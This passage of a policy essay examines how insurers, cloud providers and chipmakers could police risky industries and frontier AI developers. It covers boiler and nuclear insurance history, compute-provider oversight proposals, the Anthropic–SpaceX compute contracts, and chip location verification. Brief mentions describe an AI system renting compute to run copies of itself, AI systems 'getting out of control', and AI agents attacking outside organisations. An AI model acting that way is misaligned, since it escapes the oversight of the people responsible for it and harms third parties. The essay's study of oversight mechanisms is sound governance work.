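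In 1855 a group of Manchester manufacturers founded an association to inspect its members' boilers, partly to remove any excuse for government inspection. The association refused to sell insurance because it expected insured owners to become careless. But owners wanted cover as well as advice, and insurers that offered both took so much of the association's business that in 1864 it began to guarantee the boilers it inspected.

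Boiler insurers could do little about unsafe boilers. The chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company told a parliamentary committee in 1870 that his company could not condemn a boiler, only refuse to renew its policy. He knew of boilers that had stayed in use after the company refused, sometimes with disastrous results. Clients also disliked stopping production for a full inspection, so the company had to drop them or accept an external inspection. Some owners bought a token policy of perhaps £100 to get a cheap inspection, and the insurer sometimes skipped the inspection because it had so little money at stake.

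In 1870, independent inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of an estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers. Witnesses suggested that the inspected boilers belonged to careful owners who would have maintained them well anyway.

Deaths from boiler explosions eventually fell, from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to 39 a year between 1880 and 1885, even though industry was using far more steam. Inspection, stronger steel, machine riveting, better medical care and an 1880 law that made employers liable for more injuries to their workers may all have contributed. Bartrip thinks private inspection never brought explosions under control because it was voluntary.

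He also finds that it almost certainly delayed government action. In 1869 three members of Parliament introduced a bill for compulsory inspection. Directors of one boiler insurer went to London to lobby against it, and the sponsors withdrew it without a debate. A parliamentary committee, whose chairman also sat on the Manchester association's committee, then rejected compulsory inspection. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 went no further than requiring owners to report explosions and letting officials investigate them.

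### Steam boilers in the United States

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB) opened in Connecticut in 1866. According to HSB, its founders saw insurance as an incentive to inspect boilers and a guarantee that the inspection was good. Early policies were small. Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, gives the example of a plant with two boilers that paid $40 a year for $4,000 of cover. When he wrote, around 1916, inspection used up about half of all premiums, so customers were paying for inspections as much as for financial protection.

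Explosions did not become rarer in Hartford's first two decades. In the 1850s there were about 90 a year. Hartford recorded 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880, as Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported the following year. *Steam*, a handbook from the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox, gives 198 explosions for 1887 and describes the ten-year average as about the same. Babcock & Wilcox had a commercial reason to stress the danger of ordinary boilers, but its figure for 1880 matches Hartford's.

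These totals are weak evidence of whether Hartford's inspections worked. The country had many more boilers by the 1880s, people may have recorded explosions more thoroughly, and the figures combine insured and uninsured boilers. A fair test would compare insured and uninsured boilers of similar age and use.

The inspectors' findings are more direct evidence. Between 1906 and 1915 they recorded about 1.7 million defects and judged some 184,000 of them dangerous. Owners might have found some of these themselves, but it is very likely that at least one would have led to an explosion. Premiums also fell over the decades, from 1–1.5% of the sum insured to an average of less than 1%. This could be because insured boilers had become safer, but it could also be because thirteen companies were by then competing for the business and larger policies spread the cost of each inspection over more cover.

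Hartford also influenced boilers it did not insure. It drew up boiler standards in 1888, and the manufacturers' association adopted them a year later, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. These standards had no legal force. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) quotes a Hartford manager who blamed a defect that was "impossible to discover". If he was right, even a conscientious inspector would have passed the boiler, and only better rules on design and construction could have prevented the explosion.

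Massachusetts passed a law on boiler operation and inspection in 1907, after the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) helped overcome manufacturers' objections to government interference. ASME published a national code in 1915, and an insurance engineer sat on the committee that wrote it. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, some manufacturers opposed the code's pressure limits and some engineers found the code too complicated.

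Locomotives offer a rough comparison, because most of their boilers were uninsured. Fitch noticed that explosions decreased within a year or two after federal regulators took control of how railways designed, built and inspected these boilers. He gives no numbers and the period is short, but the decrease suggests that public rules can work without insurers.

Insurers and public authorities in the United States now share responsibility for boiler inspections. Almost every American jurisdiction requires them, and insurers' own staff can carry them out, usually at no charge to the owner, according to the insurer Cincinnati Financial. British insurers lacked this legal compulsion.

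### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, American electricity companies could not get affordable insurance for nuclear reactors and were largely unwilling to build them without it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to carry insurance, made clear who would pay for an accident and promised government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers pooled their capital to provide the cover through what is now American Nuclear Insurers (ANI).

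The owners of reactors have since replaced the government as the second source of money. Under the limits set in 2023 and 2024, an accident would draw on two layers:

- ANI's policy pays the first $500 million of claims against a site.
- The owners of all the country's reactors then share the cost, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a possible 5% surcharge. They pay in yearly instalments of about $25 million per reactor.

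With about 95 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $16 billion. The act caps liability at that amount and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further losses.

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges higher premiums to those with poor engineering ratings. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that ANI's ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with a safety index from the plant operators' institute. An insurer can therefore tell safer plants from less safe ones, although ANI's inspectors may partly rely on the same reports.

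Insurers had covered reactors for more than twenty years when part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979. Neither their inspections nor the federal regulator's prevented the accident. Operators responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations the same year. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, inspect and grade each plant. The grades are not public, but the companies' chief executives learn how their peers have done. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that covers damage to its members' own plants, considers the grades when it sets premiums.

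Shared liability gives operators a reason to accept this scrutiny and to insist on it for others. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.6 billion for an accident at a plant it had never visited. But if a badly run plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that large, the company's expected loss is $1.6 million a year, about a tenth of the owners' combined expected loss. Each owner would prefer to leave the policing to someone else, so an institute that divides the cost among them helps. Public anger after an accident could also close plants with excellent records, a risk that all the owners share and no insurance policy covers.

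American commercial reactors have had no core meltdown since 1979, but it isn't possible to say how much insurance contributed. The federal regulator tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, while the institute was starting its inspections. Unlike an insurer, the regulator can also order a plant to shut down. The premium surcharges probably mattered less than the rules or the inspections, because they were small compared with what a plant earns while it runs.

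### Why cyber insurers had less effect

Cyber insurance pays for losses from computer break-ins and failures. Insurers hoped to make networks safer, as Hartford had done with boilers. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) finds that cyber insurers did little to reduce their customers' exposure to attacks.

The first obstacle for cyber insurers was poor data. American companies had to disclose breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, which they often kept secret to protect their reputation and avoid lawsuits. Insurers therefore began by covering data breaches, where they had some data. As they expanded, attackers kept changing their methods, so past claims did not reliably predict future ones.

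Cyber insurers also rarely inspected their customers' security. They usually sent a long questionnaire instead, and a company could truthfully answer that it used encryption even if it had set it up badly. Because the answers revealed so little, insurers mostly based premiums on revenue and industry, and a company that spent more on security often paid the same premium as before.

Insurers could have made better assessments, but brokers and customers wanted the process to be quick and unobtrusive. An insurer that asked to test a company's network could lose the business to one that required only a form. British boiler insurers had met the same resistance when they asked clients to stop their engines.

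After a cyber attack, insurers supplied lawyers to oversee the investigation. The lawyers sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because an opponent might use the information in court. This protected the customer from liability but deprived the insurer of evidence about which safeguards worked. In boiler insurance, by contrast, inspectors could add the defects they found, such as cracked plates, to the company's statistics.

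In 2019 and 2020 insurers faced an unexpected surge of claims for ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, and from about 2021 many refused to cover companies that lacked basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that many insurers require such measures, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which work best.

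It is hard to tell whether the stricter demands reduced attacks. Insurers measure their results by the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. A rise in premiums lowers this ratio even if customers are no safer. Trout reports that both premiums and loss ratios have since returned to pre-pandemic levels. If so, claims must have fallen too. Better security could explain that, but so could narrower policies or a change in attackers' behavior.

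### Trout's reply and the pricing of rare disasters

Trout views insurers' record in cyber security more favourably. Insurers stayed profitable through two major attacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, which cost them about $60 million and $3 billion respectively. Their loss ratio that year was 32.4%, below the usual target of 40% to 60%. In 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike caused insured losses of between $400 million and $1.5 billion, but early reports suggest that it did not raise premiums much.

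He attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 to COVID-19. Employees suddenly worked from home on poorly protected connections, and criminals took advantage. On this view, insurers failed to foresee a pandemic's side effects but did not misjudge cyber attacks in general. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the surge in ransomware claims to 2019, before the lockdowns, so the pandemic can't be the whole explanation.

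Insurers have also not yet faced a severe cyber catastrophe. Two estimates put the insured losses from one in the United States at $24 billion and $30 billion, eight to ten times the cost of NotPetya. Trout himself notes that insurers' profits depended partly on excluding or limiting cover for catastrophes, and that sound prices for the market as a whole do not show that insurers can tell a careful customer from a careless one.

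His best case is nuclear power. A 1981 study found that insurers' premiums implied one accident with core damage in every 400 years of reactor operation, whereas the latest government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that is the difference between an accident every four years and one every 200 years. A 1992 study of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate. The insurers may have been partly lucky, since premiums include a margin for profit and uncertainty, but they had not accepted the official optimism. Their confidence has still been limited, and after inflation ANI's maximum cover is not much larger than it was in 1957.

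Trout contrasts nuclear accidents, a danger insurers had recognised, with the terrorism losses that surprised them in 2001. Insurers can also act on a warning before any losses occur. In the 1990s, they feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year. They wrote policy exclusions for such failures and pressed customers to fix their systems.

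He also thinks cyber insurance is a poor guide to how insurers would treat a few very large customers. Sending an engineer to thousands of small firms costs too much, but people in the industry told him that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention. Frontier developers are few and large, like reactor operators. Schwarcz and Wolff's reasons for doubt would still partly apply, because even an expert with full access to a developer would find little agreement on which safeguards work.

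### What the safer industries had in common

Scholars keep studying boilers and reactors because insurers played an unusually visible part in both industries. Cases chosen for that reason cannot be used to estimate how often insurance makes an industry safer, but they are useful for comparing the conditions under which insurers worked.

| | How insurers check | Can a customer avoid inspection? | Do insurers compete for customers? |
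|---|---|---|---|
| British boilers, 1870 | Visits by engineers | Yes | Yes |
| American boilers today | Visits by engineers | Rarely, because of state and local law | Yes |
| American reactors, liability cover | Visits by nuclear engineers | No | No, ANI is the only pool |
| Cyber | Mostly questionnaires | Yes | Yes |

Expert boiler inspection alone was not enough in Britain, because the owners who most needed it could refuse it. Competition between insurers seems to weaken safety standards most when inspection is voluntary, because customers can then choose the insurer that requires the least. American boiler insurers also compete, but they cannot exempt customers from inspections required by law.

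Ownership may also matter. Trout finds that nearly all the prominent successes involve mutuals, whose members gain directly from fewer accidents. But Hartford and ANI are not mutuals, and the Manchester association, which was close to one, lost business to ordinary insurers. Hartford and ANI each specialised in a single kind of risk, which let them build expertise that a general insurer would struggle to match.

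The inspectors also knew what to look for. By the 1880s, after decades of explosions, engineers understood how corrosion and cracked plates weaken a boiler. Insurers of frontier AI would have to develop comparable knowledge much faster, and preferably without similar accidents. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore want governments to start by making companies report risks and incidents. They welcome California's S.B. 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to disclose their risks and safeguards. They believe that American regulators could have required reports of cyber attacks twenty years earlier if the regulators had not relied on insurers to collect the data.

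From 1884, Britain's Board of Trade published an annual report on the boiler explosions it had investigated. Bartrip found that the reports mostly described individual accidents, with little attempt to generalise from them or suggest further reforms.

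## Contracts and filings on cloud providers' power

A cloud provider can tell how heavily a customer is using its machines without an inspection, because it runs them and bills for their time. It can also switch them off. Researchers have argued since 2023 that governments should require cloud providers to use these abilities to supervise frontier developers. The contracts that developers have signed since then give some idea of what a provider could do without such a law, and what it would lose by trying.

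### Two proposals for supervision through the cloud

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that American cloud providers verify their customers' identities, as banks must before opening an account. At the time, providers could rent out advanced chips without doing so. Under the scheme, they would keep records on customers that used very large amounts of computing power, report those that matched a high-risk profile and refuse service to those the government named. The scheme would need experts inside the Department of Commerce and similar rules abroad, since customers could otherwise move to foreign providers.

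The threshold would be a number of computing operations, and a provider can work out a customer's total from the chip-hours it bills. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips for 90 days and each performs 400 trillion operations a second, for a total of about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the threshold were 10²⁶, the provider would have to keep records on this customer. But if the developer split the work equally between four providers, each would see less than the threshold. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to cooperate against evasion, and they ask the government to explain how providers can share information without breaking antitrust law.

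Their main argument for acting through the cloud is that it is precise and reversible. A provider can limit or end a customer's access at any time, whereas a government cannot take back an exported chip. Identity checks might also stop an AI system from renting computing power to run copies of itself, because it would have to pass as a legitimate company.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, went further and gave providers four roles:

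- As securers, they protect models and training data from theft and attack.
- As record keepers, they store information on who used how much computing, which investigators can consult after an incident.
- As verifiers, they check customers' identities and confirm, for example, that a model has any licence the law requires.
- As enforcers, they restrict computing for customers that break the rules, and disable AI systems that get out of control.

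The first two roles are close to what providers already do for business reasons. The other two would make providers gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense, backed by the government as regulator.

Some developers, including Google and Meta, act as their own cloud provider, training models in data centres they own. Heim and colleagues argue that a developer should not escape the rules by classing its computing as internal. But a company that is its own provider would be keeping records on itself, so somebody else would have to check them.

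### What a provider can see

A cloud provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and when. Heim and colleagues think it could probably also tell from technical data whether the chips are training a large model or running a finished one. Training keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, while a finished model answers many separate requests. But a customer might try to disguise one kind of work as the other, and the methods for telling them apart still need to become harder to evade.

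Cloud providers cannot see what a customer's model does. Without access to the customer's code and data, a provider currently cannot verify what kind of data the model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, which keeps data hidden from the provider while the chips process it, will eventually let developers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but this needs more research.

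In the worked example, the supplier had to catch more than 40% of skipped safety work. A cloud provider relying on its own records might catch most oversized training runs but almost no skipped tests. It could therefore enforce an agreed pause in training, or a cap on the size of training runs, much better than a testing standard, for which it would need reports from an evaluator inside the AI company.

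### The American customer-identification rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 took up part of this idea, calling for providers to identify their foreign customers and to report any that trained highly capable models. In January 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed a rule to carry this out. President Trump revoked the order a year later, before the department had issued a final rule. The revocation removed only part of the rule's legal basis, because an order from January 2021 had also called for identity checks on foreign customers.

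Even if finalized, the rule would have done little to create common safety standards among American developers, because it covered only foreign customers. It also did not require providers to ask whether a customer had tested its models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the record keeping to American customers developing frontier models, and then add verification and enforcement. Where no law gives providers these roles, they have to write any safety conditions into their contracts.

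### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, describes its contracts with cloud providers in unusual detail. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports the terms with Amazon and SpaceX, and Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* those with Google.

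| Supplier | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Google | Up to $114.5 billion | Through 2033 |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |

The amounts are similar, but the Amazon figure is a minimum and the SpaceX figure is a maximum. Amazon's minimum averages $11 billion a year, while SpaceX will charge about $37 billion a year once it has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. But either side can end the SpaceX agreements in the first half of 2027. If one did so at the first opportunity, Anthropic would pay SpaceX at most about $19 billion from December 2026 onwards.

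Anthropic's commitments of all kinds totaled about $895.4 billion in its amended filing of 2 November. About $213.8 billion of this depends on conditions, such as a supplier's ability to raise money, or falls under arrangements with termination rights, according to *Anthropic, Amended*, from the analyst newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026). National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under arrangements with no fixed amount. In September, Reuters had reported from an earlier confidential draft that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. About 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* recounts.

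A developer that must pay for unused capacity will find it expensive to leave, which gives its provider more power to impose conditions. But the provider has also promised to deliver, so it normally can't add a safety condition halfway through a ten-year contract unless the contract allows for one. Amazon's best opportunity was in April 2026, before it finalised its agreement, and it may not have another as good until the 2030s. A provider on short contracts can ask for safety conditions at every renewal, much as an insurer can.

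Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly compete with it and might restrict its access to computing or raise the price, according to NDTV Profit's *Hyperscalers Turn Rivals?*. It also warned that some suppliers depend on outside financing and might deliver capacity late or not at all. For example, $34.9 billion of its commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to lease the building.

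Anthropic's precautions against these commercial risks would also protect it if a supplier refused service on safety grounds. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports, citing Fortune, that Anthropic has built software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says that having several suppliers gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller developer, but that contracted capacity may still lack power and permits.

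OpenAI has published less. Its postponed share offering is not due until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so investors have no comparable prospectus. In 2025 it announced purchases of more than $300 billion from Oracle over five years, $250 billion from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon over seven years. As part of its deal, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. These totals are about a year old and newer deals may have changed them, but they suggest that OpenAI, like Anthropic, has avoided relying on one provider.

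### SpaceX as Anthropic's landlord

SpaceX, which has merged with Musk's AI company xAI, rents data centres to Anthropic while developing its own Grok models. In February 2026 Musk called Anthropic's Claude models "misanthropic and evil". By May, after spending time with the company's leaders, he wrote that he was impressed and that they cared about doing the right thing, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*.

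SpaceX also had a more practical reason to rent out Colossus 1, its data centre in Memphis. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that the company had trouble connecting the data centre to its other sites because the links were too slow and the chips did not match.

On 20 May SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Eight days later Musk called it a 180-day lease. Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic* quotes him as saying SpaceX had asked for the short term. He promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp", but said SpaceX might need the capacity back if computing became very scarce.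 The two descriptions are compatible because the terms in June's final prospectus allowed notice only after the first three months, and the 90 days' notice brought the shortest possible lease to about six months.

The short notice period also helped SpaceX answer a question from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies have to file any contract on which their business substantially depends, and the SEC asked whether SpaceX had considered filing its agreements with Anthropic. SpaceX replied that it did not depend on them, because either side could leave without penalty and it could easily rent the capacity to someone else or use it for its own models. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms SpaceX disclosed in June with those Anthropic disclosed in October.

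| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | $43.75–46.25 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Earliest notice | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

Under the June terms, SpaceX could have given notice from about August and taken the capacity back by early November. Under the new terms, for which Anthropic pays much more, SpaceX can't give notice until January 2027, and Anthropic keeps the first part of the capacity until about early April.

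Musk has also said that SpaceX could reclaim the computing if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The terms in the table contain no such condition, and in May he said he wanted a way out in case of a computing shortage. From January, SpaceX will be able to give 90 days' notice for any reason, but that is a long time if a model is already causing serious damage. Before January, SpaceX would have to rely on some emergency clause that neither company's summary of the terms mentions, or break the contract and risk a lawsuit. Egan and Heim point out that a provider can shut off access at any time, which is technically possible, but the contract may not allow it.

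In July Musk made his threat less credible by promising never to cut Anthropic off from SpaceX's computing "in a way that hurt them badly", according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Chief Elon Musk Says Anthropic Is ‘Clear AI Leader’*. Keeping this promise would remove most of SpaceX's leverage. The promise is unlikely to bind the company because it was a social media post, but Musk's warning about harm to humanity is unlikely to bind it either.

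### Who would judge the harm

SpaceX competes with Anthropic, and its own managers would have to decide that harm to humanity had occurred before withdrawing computing on those grounds. SpaceX launched Grok 4.5 the day before Musk's July promise. Its filing described Grok 5 as training at Colossus II, a site it shares with Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. Evicting Anthropic would free chips for Grok and slow a rival, so people would have good reason to doubt SpaceX's judgment even if Anthropic's models were dangerous.

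Harm to humanity is also a very loose standard. Most people would apply it to a model that helped someone build a biological weapon. But in February, three months before his company rented a data centre to Anthropic, Musk accused Claude of bias against white people, Asians, heterosexuals and men. A compute provider that believed this might conclude that the model was already harming humanity.

When Google judges certificate authorities that compete with its own, outsiders can check many of the faults. A cloud provider judging an AI developer would need some other source of evidence that both companies trusted. Anthropic has given six employees of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, access to its internal tools and systems, although Anthropic can have specified confidential information redacted.

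SpaceX and Anthropic could agree to let such an evaluator, rather than SpaceX, decide whether Anthropic had broken a safety condition. The contract would have to define a breach and give Anthropic time to correct it, as the banks' loan covenants do. It would also need a faster procedure for emergencies.

Anthropic would have little reason to accept such terms from one cloud provider if OpenAI's providers asked for nothing similar. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. A condition that every major provider applied would fit this position better, if competition law allowed it.

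### What each side would lose

An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.0 billion. SpaceX now earns more than half its money by renting computing to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic will pay $9.3 billion a quarter. If SpaceX's other revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, those payments would make up about half of its total revenue. This is hard to reconcile with SpaceX's claim in June that it did not depend on the agreements, although the contract was much smaller then.

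How much SpaceX would lose by evicting Anthropic depends on how soon it finds a new tenant and what that tenant pays. If one moved in at once at the same price, SpaceX would lose nothing. If the data centres stood empty for two months and then rented for 80% of the old price, SpaceX would collect $24.8 billion over the year instead of $37.2 billion, a loss of $12.4 billion.

SpaceX's letter to the SEC implied something close to the second case, and a severe chip shortage could make it realistic. But few companies could take over a lease this large. Anthropic says it pays significantly more for short-term computing than for comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, so a tenant who wanted a long lease would probably expect a discount. SpaceX could use the chips for Grok instead, but Musk has warned that renting them out might be more profitable than developing new AI capabilities.

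Anthropic probably depends on SpaceX even more for now. Its short-term computing cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter, equal to about half of its spending on compute and infrastructure. Anthropic does not name the supplier, but the sum is close to what SpaceX received from its largest customer. Because this computing costs more, it would make up less than half of Anthropic's actual capacity.

Anthropic intends to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centres open. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop the SpaceX agreements first. Many of the replacements will take time, however. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments after September 2027. SpaceX's leverage should therefore be greatest in the first half of 2027, when it can give notice and Anthropic has few alternatives, and then shrink as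 those alternatives arrive. A safety condition might speed up this decline, because Anthropic has the same right to leave on 90 days' notice.

Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and resell its models as well as supplying its computing. Google and Microsoft also bought shares privately when Anthropic went public on 19 November, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). If Amazon or Google cut off Anthropic's computing, it would lose a large customer and reduce the value of its own investment. Shareholders would also suffer from an AI disaster, which gives them some reason to insist on precautions, but the revenue lost by cutting Anthropic off would be certain and immediate.

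### Customers that cloud providers have cut off

Cloud providers sometimes drop customers because of their conduct. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler because it considered Parler unable to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, but a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service. The site returned with a smaller host about five weeks after going offline. A frontier developer could not move so easily, because far more companies can host a website than can supply tens of thousands of advanced chips.

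In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. A newspaper investigation had found that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's data and had relied on its own business records. By the time Microsoft acted, the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere.

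In both cases the evidence came from outside the provider's own monitoring. Anyone could read the posts on Parler, and journalists uncovered the phone recordings. When an AI developer skips a safety test, there is no similar public evidence. The customers were also small relative to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, so neither company gave up much revenue. These cases show that a provider can refuse a customer on principle and survive a court challenge, but they are weak evidence of what it would do if the customer supplied a third of its income.

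SpaceX's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 are a closer test. The companies signed and amended their agreements between May and October, and AI agents attacked outside organisations that summer. In its filing, Anthropic cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of the unintended results of AI autonomy. Over those months, the maximum Anthropic might pay SpaceX rose from about $46 billion to $120.5 billion. SpaceX may have asked for safety assurances in private, but the larger lease also made it more expensive for SpaceX to act if Anthropic broke them.

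## Supply records and conduct of chipmakers and foundries

A developer that loses its cloud provider can look for another, but almost every provider uses chips that TSMC made on ASML's machines. Chipmakers and their suppliers are therefore much harder to avoid than cloud providers, but they know much less about what developers do with the chips.

### Concentration and distance

| Stage | Concentration (a monopoly scores 10,000) | Who buys |
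|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines | ASML has a monopoly (10,000) | Chip factories |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC does most of it (8,100) | Chip designers |
| Foundry production of all kinds | TSMC has 72.5% (about 5,350) | Chip designers |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three firms make nearly all of it (above 3,000) | Chip designers |
| Accelerators | Nvidia is dominant | Cloud providers and developers |
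| Cloud services | Several large providers (1,410) | Developers |

The scores for ASML, packaging and cloud services are Akimitsu's. The foundry score follows from market shares for the second quarter of 2026. *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (The Tribune, 2026) puts TSMC first with 72.5%, Samsung second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%. TSMC's share was 64.4% in 2024, according to *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (Chang and Huang, 2026). These figures cover all chips, including cheap ones for household appliances, so they understate TSMC's share of the advanced chips that AI needs.

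High-bandwidth memory sits next to the processor and feeds it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Google and Amazon design accelerators that compete with Nvidia's, but TSMC makes those too, so a developer that switches to them is no less dependent on TSMC.

A refused buyer would also struggle to find spare capacity. TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre production lines were already full in the second quarter, and a new advanced factory takes years to build. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects demand for AI infrastructure to exceed the supply of components for years, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI*.

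The early stages are the most concentrated because they are so expensive to enter and have so few customers. ASML spent decades and billions of dollars developing its machines, and only a handful of factories can afford them. But the machines print circuits for phones as well as for AI. According to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, even TSMC, one step closer to the developer, got 21% of its revenue from smartphones in the third quarter of 2026 and 68% from high-performance computing, a category broader than AI. If ASML refused a machine to a factory because of one AI developer, it would also hurt all the factory's other customers.

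### How TSMC lost track of a chip

TSMC receives its customers' designs, but it may not know who will use the finished chips. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei and found a chip made by TSMC, although US export controls had long barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the chip, and told the US authorities. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. In November the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain advanced chips used in AI.

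TSMC acted quickly once it learned of the problem. But it learned from an outside laboratory that could examine a physical product, and examining a chip cannot reveal a skipped safety test. The law also required TSMC to act, and it gave up only a small customer, so its conduct is weak evidence of how it would treat Nvidia.

### What a chipmaker could make conditional

| Means | When it works | Could it require safety testing? |
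|---|---|---|
| Sales terms | Before delivery, and later through the contract | Yes, if someone else certifies the testing |
| Allocation of scarce chips | Before delivery | Yes, by serving certified developers first |
| Software licences and updates | After delivery | Yes, but software already installed may keep working |
| Repairs and spare parts | After delivery | Yes, but slowly |
| Functions built into the chip | After delivery | Only if the chip needs a permit that someone can withhold |

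The simplest way for a chipmaker to enforce a standard is through its sales terms, by selling only to developers with a valid audit certificate. Many developers rent their chips, though, so the chipmaker would also have to get cloud providers to require the certificate from their customers.

Allocating scarce chips may be the cheapest way for a chipmaker to enforce safety standards. Suppose Nvidia can make a million chips and has orders for 1.5 million. It could fill certified developers' orders first and let the others wait. It would still sell a million chips, so favouring certified developers would cost it almost nothing while the shortage lasted.

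Neither method affects chips that a developer already has. Suppose a developer and its rivals each own 600,000 chips. If suppliers refuse to sell to the developer while each rival adds 300,000 chips in a year, the developer will end the year with a third fewer chips than each rival, but it can still run every model it has already trained. Refusing new chips would therefore do more to slow the developer's next model than to stop it from running a dangerous one it already has.

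A chipmaker would normally use software or licences to act on chips after delivery. *'Kill switch'* (Sharma, 2026) explains that a chip can stop itself from starting or block certain work if it detects a breach, but only if its maker deliberately built in that ability. Sharma knows of no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitted disabling customers' chips because of an export violation. ASML has similar power over chip factories because its machines need regular maintenance, but if the machines stopped working, the factory would stop making chips for all its customers.

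### Location checks and permits to run

Most proposals for built-in functions aim to reveal where a chip is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that uses signal delay to estimate distance. A server at a known location sends a message to the chip, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip that should be in Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It can't be in China, because even Hainan, the nearest province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. A slow reply proves much less, since network congestion can also cause it.

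A September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found this method the most effective and economical, according to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*. However, the method can reveal smuggling only after the fact and cannot shut off the chip.

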